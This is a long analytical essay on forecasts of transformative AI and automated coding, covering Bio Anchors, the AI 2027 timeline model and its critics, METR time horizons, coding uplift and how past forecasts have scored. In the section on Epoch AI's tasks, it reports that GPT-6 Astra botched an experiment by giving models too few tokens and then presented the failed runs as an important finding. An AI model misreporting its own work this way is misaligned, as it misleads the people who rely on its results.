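Defenders of the anchors also point to other cases in which engineers have copied nature. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* says that comparing natural and artificial designs "kinda sorta works" where the answer is known, but admits that the evidence is thin. In a comment reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific weakness in the comparisons Cotra used to help judge how far AI lagged behind the brain, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had little to do with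 the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they couldn't show how close AI was at the time.

### What the inputs got wrong

Cotra's median date is still decades away, but her inputs can be checked now, and some were very accurate. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

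In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model to identify the main error. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, which makes their forecast about 230 times too low over five years. Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, which alone produces a 65-fold error over five years. The remaining error, a factor of about 3.6, came partly from longer training runs, which they had left out.

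Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She slowed this to one halving every two to three years, or 26% to 41% a year, because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but could improve the training of a transformative model only indirectly. The measured rate was already too low for her purpose, and her adjustment lowered it further. Alexander's explanation is that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 model was an easy task.

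Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and got AGI in 2030. The simplified forecast gives the same year for the medium-horizon anchor if compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 and algorithms improve threefold a year. Alexander says correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. In the simplified version, this is true only if her ceiling on algorithmic progress is removed, which gives a date of 2032. Otherwise, threefold yearly gains reach the ceiling of 1,000 in 2026 and the date stays at 2043.

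The commenter who defended the anchors attributes the late date instead to Cotra leaving out AI's contribution to AI research. Davidson's model shows that this omission matters for forecasts of the 2030s. But it can't explain much of the error up to 2025, when AI was still doing little of the research.

The anchors themselves are harder to score. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, some 20 times the lifetime anchor's median. Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so that anchor now looks too low. Alexander thinks horizons of seconds are ruled out and horizons of years are unlikely. He adds that using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this was due to sound method or luck.

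Alexander also argues that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by February 2026. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count. Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's, but so far the dates have moved earlier because the existing approach improved faster than she assumed.

By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single fixed values for the rates at which compute got cheaper and algorithms improved. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

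Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. She attributed the change largely to further thought and conversations, and less to events in the world. Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why forecasters didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role.

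## How long a task must an AI finish before it can replace a programmer?

Cotra's date depended most on the compute a transformative model would need, which nobody could measure. Several newer forecasts of when AI will take over the programming at a leading lab start instead from METR's time horizon. It measures current AI ability, but the forecaster still has to decide what length of task is equivalent to a programmer's job.

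### AI 2027's timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A research supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each put their own inputs into the same model. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend in six steps:

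1. Start from the current 80% time horizon, which they set at 15 minutes.
2. Choose a doubling time. The best guess was 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.
3. Choose a curve. They gave a probability of about 40% to 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest to steady exponential growth.
4. Choose a threshold. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real work.
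5. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
6. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

A computer program ran these steps many times with inputs drawn at random, which produced a range of dates.

The first four steps are easy to do by hand. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half of work (250 hours) takes 10 doublings, and going to ten years of work (20,000 hours) takes 16.3. At a steady pace, *n* doublings take 4.5 × *n* months. On the superexponential curve, they take:

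4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

| Threshold | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. Using the higher threshold delays the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve but by less than eight on the superexponential one, so how much the threshold matters depends largely on the curve.

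### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the supplement and its code in 2025 and objected most to the superexponential curve. With the best-guess inputs, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. In the hand calculation, starting 60 billion times lower delays Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months, so the measured starting horizon contributes little to the forecast.

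The supplement gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth, including that METR's trend had recently been faster and that people seem to need fewer new skills to go from week-long tasks to year-long ones than from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. titotal doubted that the second reason holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks than for long ones. The recent speed-up could also be a shift to a faster but steady growth rate, so it does not point to superexponential growth in particular. To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

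A third reason was that an AI able to match people at everything should have an infinite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure of this, because METR measures how often a model succeeds rather than how it compares with people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. titotal thought that even a thousand-year horizon would require a superintelligence. One reader answered that the AI would also get a thousand years' worth of time for the task, so it would need to be no cleverer than an immortal graduate. This is a good reply about what long horizons mean, but it doesn't explain how fast they could grow. Under the model's best-guess estimates, the horizon would rise from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asked what could improve an AI that much in that time, since the model treats the speed-up from AI doing research as a separate step.

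When run backwards, that separate step implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI assistants was 3% to 30%. The team had also circulated a graph of METR's data with a curve that did not come from the model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several, including the graph's labelling. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better model. Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median date significantly. He also agreed that the model's many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust its forecast, and said he had probably tuned them to his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to. But Kokotajlo had moved his own median to 2028 largely because of the model.

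titotal was right that the data could not justify the curve. That doesn't make the early dates wrong, because they don't depend on it. At the steady 89-day doubling time that METR later found for 50% horizons, Jurkovic's ten doublings would take 29 months, the same as on the superexponential curve.

### From three years to one

The group's next version, the AI Futures Model, forecasts when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar date. The forecaster picks the horizon an AC would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that horizon requires. The model then simulates how fast a lab's effective compute grows, including AI's own contribution to the research, to estimate when the lab will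 reach that amount.

Three months after releasing the model, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons. They had switched to METR's revised tasks, added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

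Suppose that the 80% horizon was one hour in April 2026. Three working years are 6,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings away, which would take 69 months at Kokotajlo's old doubling time and 50 at his new one. Lowering the threshold to 2,000 hours saves another 1.6 doublings:

4 months × log₂(3) = 6.3 months

In a simple extrapolation, the shorter doubling time makes the date 19 months earlier, and the lower threshold makes it about six months earlier. The shorter doubling time is based mostly on METR's measurements, but the lower threshold is based on an impression, and nobody could check from a published series whether Opus 4.6 justified a threshold of one year, two years or six months.

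Kokotajlo also counted Opus 4.6 twice. Its long measured horizon supported the faster trend, and its impressiveness led him to lower the threshold. He could defend this, because how fast horizons grow and how long a horizon an AC needs are separate questions. If a model with a horizon of several hours is more useful to programmers than he expected, he has reason to think an AC needs a shorter horizon than he had assumed. But his enthusiasm for the model could easily affect both estimates.

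### When the threshold matters

The faster time horizons grow, the less a disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date. A threefold disagreement shifts the date by 11 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, but would shift it by only about three months at a doubling time of two months. At a four-month doubling time, even the 80-fold disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic shifts it by 25 months. Whether an AC needs a time horizon of one year or three then changes the date by about half a year, which is less than the error in most of the other inputs.

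This relies on growth staying fast until the higher threshold. The following table starts from a horizon of one hour and a first doubling of four months, and changes only how the later doublings compare with the first:

| Each doubling takes | Months to a 1-year horizon | Months to a 3-year horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27.4 | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| The same time | 43.9 | 50.2 | 6.3 |
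| 10% more time than the last | 73.8 | 92.3 | 18.5 |

With a slowdown, the same disagreement over the threshold makes forecast dates differ by three times as much. If progress follows a sigmoid, the difference could be even larger. For example, if horizons levelled off at 2,500 hours, AI would pass the one-year threshold but never reach the three-year one. The choice of threshold therefore matters more to people who expect a slowdown than to people who expect an explosion.

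Extrapolating from the doubling time also can't give a date if no task length is enough. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered it unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC), and even "whether any finite value would". Unlike a model on METR's tasks, a programmer also has to find out what colleagues want, notice when the specification is wrong, and keep a system running while dozens of other people change it. If these abilities don't improve along with the time horizon, an AI could finish year-long tasks of METR's kind and a lab would still need its programmers.

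### Coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an AC needs, and prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading labs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If *u* is the uplift now and *U* the uplift at which an AC arrives, the wait is:

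doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. With these values, the formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028.

An uplift threshold is easier to estimate than a task length because an AC should, almost by definition, make engineers many times as productive. Kokotajlo's 20 is reduced from the full model's median of 32 because labs can get coding done less efficiently with AI than with people, but using 32 would add less than four months. The shape of the curve also matters less, because only about four doublings remain. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the date would move by three months, compared with 17 months for a one-year time horizon in the table above.

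The difficulty is in the starting point. METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study published in February 2026, but thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4, on a geometric average. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after weighing these and other sources. The date is much more sensitive to that choice than to the threshold:

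| Uplift in August 2026 | Threshold | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |

Forecasters know roughly what AI's current time horizon is, but not how long it must be to replace a programmer. They have a better idea of how much uplift would be required, but their estimates of current uplift differ by a factor of 75 (3 against 0.04, after subtracting 1 from each).

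The doubling time is also partly a matter of opinion. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the model in use at the second survey was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt's impression that progress is slower.

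OpenAI has asked its researchers a question that is closer to the definition of an AC. In its November survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If output is proportional to headcount, this implies an uplift of about 1.7, because the remaining 60% would have to work that many times as fast to make up the loss. By the same arithmetic, an uplift of 20 would be worth 95% of the headcount. The question was hypothetical, but a lab could ask it every quarter and publish the results. The threshold for an AC would be close to 100%, whatever one thinks about task lengths.

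The other new method uses revenue, which is easier to verify than uplift. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But as with Erdil's $20 trillion figure for remote work, someone has to decide how much revenue would show that AI had replaced programmers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. It would be more so if the methods were independent. The same few people chose the inputs to each, and all three feed into the same simulation of effective compute. Between those people the differences remain large:

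| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These are their overall forecasts from August, before a further revision in November. They assume that labs go as fast as is technically feasible. Three colleagues with the same model and data have medians spread over more than two years and 90% dates spread over forty years.

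### Test tasks and tasks at work

Lifland's original ten-year threshold included an allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones, but he had no data to calculate it from. Naam tries to measure the difference by estimating the 80% time horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then comparing them with horizons from the two companies' records of their own work. The horizons based on test scores are 33 times as long as those based on work records for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google. He takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

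Naam also gives much higher ratios, 133 and 177, which compare a 26.7-hour estimate for the frontier as a whole on 1 September with the companies' records. Part of that difference may be that another company had a better model. Dividing 26.7 hours by each ratio gives the internal horizons behind the comparison, about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

Twelve minutes looks short next to OpenAI's claims for its agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because succeeding at some long tasks with supervision is far easier than succeeding at 80% of them alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that, in the same September data, more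 than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November figures, which EconoTimes reports, allow a rough check. They give the share of tasks that agents completed without human help in two bands of estimated human effort. The last two columns below come from fitting METR's logistic curve through the two rates, placing the bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

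| Month (2026) | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his reading of OpenAI's data holds up. But the October figure is extrapolated a long way from tasks of two hours or more, and a small change in the data would change it a lot. If the success rate in the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

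Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the test-based forecasts. The table supports this for the 80% horizon, where the implied doubling time is about 19 months, but for the 50% horizon it is five months, not far from METR's 3.6. The difference may come from the curve-fitting effect that also lowers some of METR's 80% horizons, because success on the longer tasks improved proportionally more. It could also be real, if agents are getting better at hard tasks while still making careless mistakes on easy ones. Success rates for tasks of ten or twenty minutes would show which explanation is right.

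The two kinds of horizon differ for several reasons besides ability. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, unlike the newcomers METR times, so work that METR would record as four hours might count as one or two at OpenAI. Some real tasks are also impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If a tenth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be 26 minutes instead of 16. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they assign harder work as agents improve, the success rates understate the progress.

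Naam's test figures also have weaknesses. They are converted from an index, and a 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success is well beyond the range in which METR considers its older tasks reliable. Together, these problems could easily explain a several-fold gap, but probably not the full 33-fold gap, because METR also found that agents do worse on messy work and on tasks that require judgement.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded alone at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code to run and serve models. A lab that wanted to do without programmers would need the coding figure to rise, but that would raise the average only slightly if most of the tasks were of other kinds.

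### What a 33-fold gap does to the date

A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months each. If real work always lags the tests by that factor, a forecaster can keep METR's trend and add 18 months to its predicted dates.

Naam denies that the lag is constant, and the forecast depends heavily on whether he is right. Starting from an internal horizon of 12 minutes, reaching the one-year threshold requires 13.3 doublings. That would take four years at METR's pace, five and a half years if the horizon doubles every five months, as OpenAI's 50% horizon does, and about 21 years at the pace of OpenAI's 80% horizon. Fast growth no longer limits how much the disagreement changes the forecast, because the disagreement is about the growth rate itself.

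Adding 18 months may also count the same problem twice. Kokotajlo's one-year horizon is a year on METR's scale, and he presumably sets it that high because METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones. With a 33-fold gap, a year on that scale corresponds to about 61 hours of real work. A lab might well do without its programmers once AI could complete a week and a half of real, messy work alone four times out of five. In that case the threshold already accounts for the gap, and the forecast date shouldn't move. The full correction applies only if a forecaster meant a year of real work, and forecasters usually publish thresholds without specifying which kind of year they mean.

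### Epoch AI's own jobs

Another approach is to ask an employer whether the work is acceptable. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

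Unlike a time horizon, this scale has a built-in threshold. But 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to the threshold, since they may have met the easier requirements first, which is Bar-Hillel's objection again. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew the field would have had to catch the mistake, and reading closely enough to do that takes up much of the time the AI saved.

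The models that Hong tested in November also fell short, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. The result is weak evidence about when an AC will arrive, because it applies to one small research organisation and much of the work isn't programming.

Scores on real work are rising, however. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, from architecture to web applications, to a standard a paying client would accept. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, although the newer models also had better supporting software.

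Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI removed chart-making from the test and now partly automate it with AI in their daily work. If they keep removing tasks that AI can do, the average will cover only the work it still gets wrong, and could stay near 65% even as Epoch AI automates more tasks.

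## How have measured AI forecasts scored so far?

Many forecasts of quantities such as time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue can now be checked against actual results. Most of these forecasters expected too little, unlike Simon, who expected too much too soon. Forecasts of when AI will replace a lab's programmers are based on such quantities, but they cannot be scored yet.

### METR's line after March 2025

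In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes with seven-month doublings, but allowed that faster growth could bring one-month AI in 2027. Doubling every four months from the same starting point leads to August 2027, so a four-month line is a fair stand-in for that faster scenario. The two lines give these values for later models:

| Model | Seven-month line | Four-month line | METR's measurement |
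|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | 12 hours |
| Best models in METR's November 2026 update | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | About 40 hours |

The seven-month line was too low every time, and by a growing factor. It doesn't reach 12 hours until May 2027, 15 months after Opus 4.6 did. Ordinary statistical error can't explain the gap, because even at 166 days per doubling, the fastest rate in the published 95% interval, the line gives 3.5 hours for February 2026, while the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 explains part of the gap, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55 to adjust for this leaves 7.7 hours, still three times the line's value.

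The four-month line stayed within a factor of about two. Forecasters with the same data could therefore do well or badly depending on which year they started their fit from. METR's central forecast used the longer, slower record.

### Two forecasters who adjusted the trend

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought much more reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour horizons by that summer. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without very large jumps. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but Greenblatt suspected a one-time gain from o3 and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. From GPT-5's starting point, that gives 4.8 hours for February 2026 and about 15 hours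 for November, while METR's figures are 12 and 40 hours. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, and the performance of the next few models suggests that he was. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. He moved the probability back up to a bit below 30%. He had also expected horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but he now thinks they are around 20 times as long.

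In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest reported horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of December, while doubling every four months would have given 46. Cotra's median was 24 hours, which she set above the 2019 trend to allow for the recent, faster growth continuing. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

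Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. The January median was too low compared with the working week that Faisal reported in November. The March revision may prove too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months at the current pace, unless the newest models are already well ahead of those METR tested.

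A second January forecast, for the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been more accurate. Cotra added a year's growth at the recent rate, 15.5 points, to the top score of 154 and got 169. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166. The two results differ mainly because the index kept rising at roughly its earlier rate while time horizons did not, rather than because of her method.

### AI 2027's first year

*AI 2027* combined extrapolated series with judgements about companies and governments. Its lead authors graded it in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, the world had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the predictions, all from April 2025, were:

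| Quantity | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories of prediction, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Even for a single measured series, the grade can depend on which curve counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, which would make the forecast almost perfect. But they grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the group first circulated, which contained an error, and by that curve the forecast was about 50% too fast.

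In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then its forecasters had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out early misses. They also conceded that the scenario was less accurate about mid-2026 than about the start of the year. For example, China had not consolidated its AI projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents.

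*AI 2027* is the main example here of a forecast that was too fast. In November, however, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Surveys and tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The users underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias.

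The tournament's forecasts were not very accurate, however. Prieto used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecaster who treats every value in the range as equally likely. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, and doubts that some of them were relevant. The computing questions, for instance, were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

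AI researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well, but those surveyed in 2022 did badly. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the two surveys, which asked when AI would reach the same 32 milestones. Of the milestones he could score by 2023, the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 had placed six too early and six too late. They gave the correct year, 2023, for AI writing a high-school history essay. The researchers surveyed in 2022 placed nine milestones too late and none too early, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% intervals. Three had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT reached another five about three months later, although the median answers had been four to ten years.

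Alexander's explanation is that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. Six years passed between the surveys, and the typical forecast date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 result was partly luck. It also looks better because the assessment stops in 2023. The same researchers expected AI to match the top entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in 2051, yet AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

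That medal also surprised superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, they gave it a 2.3% chance of coming so soon, while experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there was by 2024.

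Forecasts made at the start of 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by about 2030:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
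| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was the worst, partly because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before. The starting value was also out of date, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks.

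### Trend-followers against experts

The 2022 tournament comes closest to a direct comparison of expert judgement and trend extrapolation. On its 38 resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the algorithm either. This gives only limited support to extrapolation in AI forecasting, because most of the questions weren't about AI, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where a forecast that things will continue as before is hard to beat.

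In April and May 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters forecast the longest 80% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively, up from 1.5. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Extending the 1.5 hours along METR's old trend of seven-month doublings also gives 3.4 hours for December, so the panel did no better than the trend. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, while the trend gives late 2027.

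On benchmarks and time horizons, people who extended a recent trend mostly came closer than people who answered from a general impression, though the two groups rarely forecast the same questions in the same year. Both usually underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached a similar conclusion in October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He ranks superforecasters as the most pessimistic over the previous 18 months, followed by AI experts. His own "continuation of trend" figures were also too low. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

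Expecting transformative AI soon made little difference to accuracy. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of *AI 2027*'s publishers finished 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 entrants in the 2025 survey, and that their least accurate answers predicted faster progress than occurred. But across all respondents, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy on the benchmark questions between those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later.

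### Few independent tests

None of the time-horizon forecasts has run for even two years, and short forecasts barely separate good methods from bad ones. METR's seven-month and four-month lines differ by a factor of 1.5 after five months and almost 5 after 21 months. Measurement errors can also be as large as forecast errors. ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is more than the difference between Cotra's forecast of 24 hours and the 40 hours METR found, but much less than the factor of six by which the seven-month line missed.

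The forecasts aren't independent either. METR's trend line, Greenblatt's update, Cotra's median and the expert panel's forecast were all about the same series. A single speed-up made all four too low, so they count as closer to one miss than to four.

Many of the same people are involved in both making and scoring the forecasts. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, works at METR, whose measurements determine how her forecast scores. Nikola Jurkovic supplied one set of inputs for *AI 2027*'s timeline model and contributed to METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write Epoch AI's analysis of the survey. Its forecasters published their calculations and reported unflattering results, but an outside grader might have included different predictions or averaged them differently.

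No forecast of when AI will cross a threshold has had a proper test. In April 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, and he set his own median later, at 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. By November he and his colleagues expected a harder milestone, an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, during 2027. Until one of these milestones is reached, people can only judge the old forecasts against newer ones.

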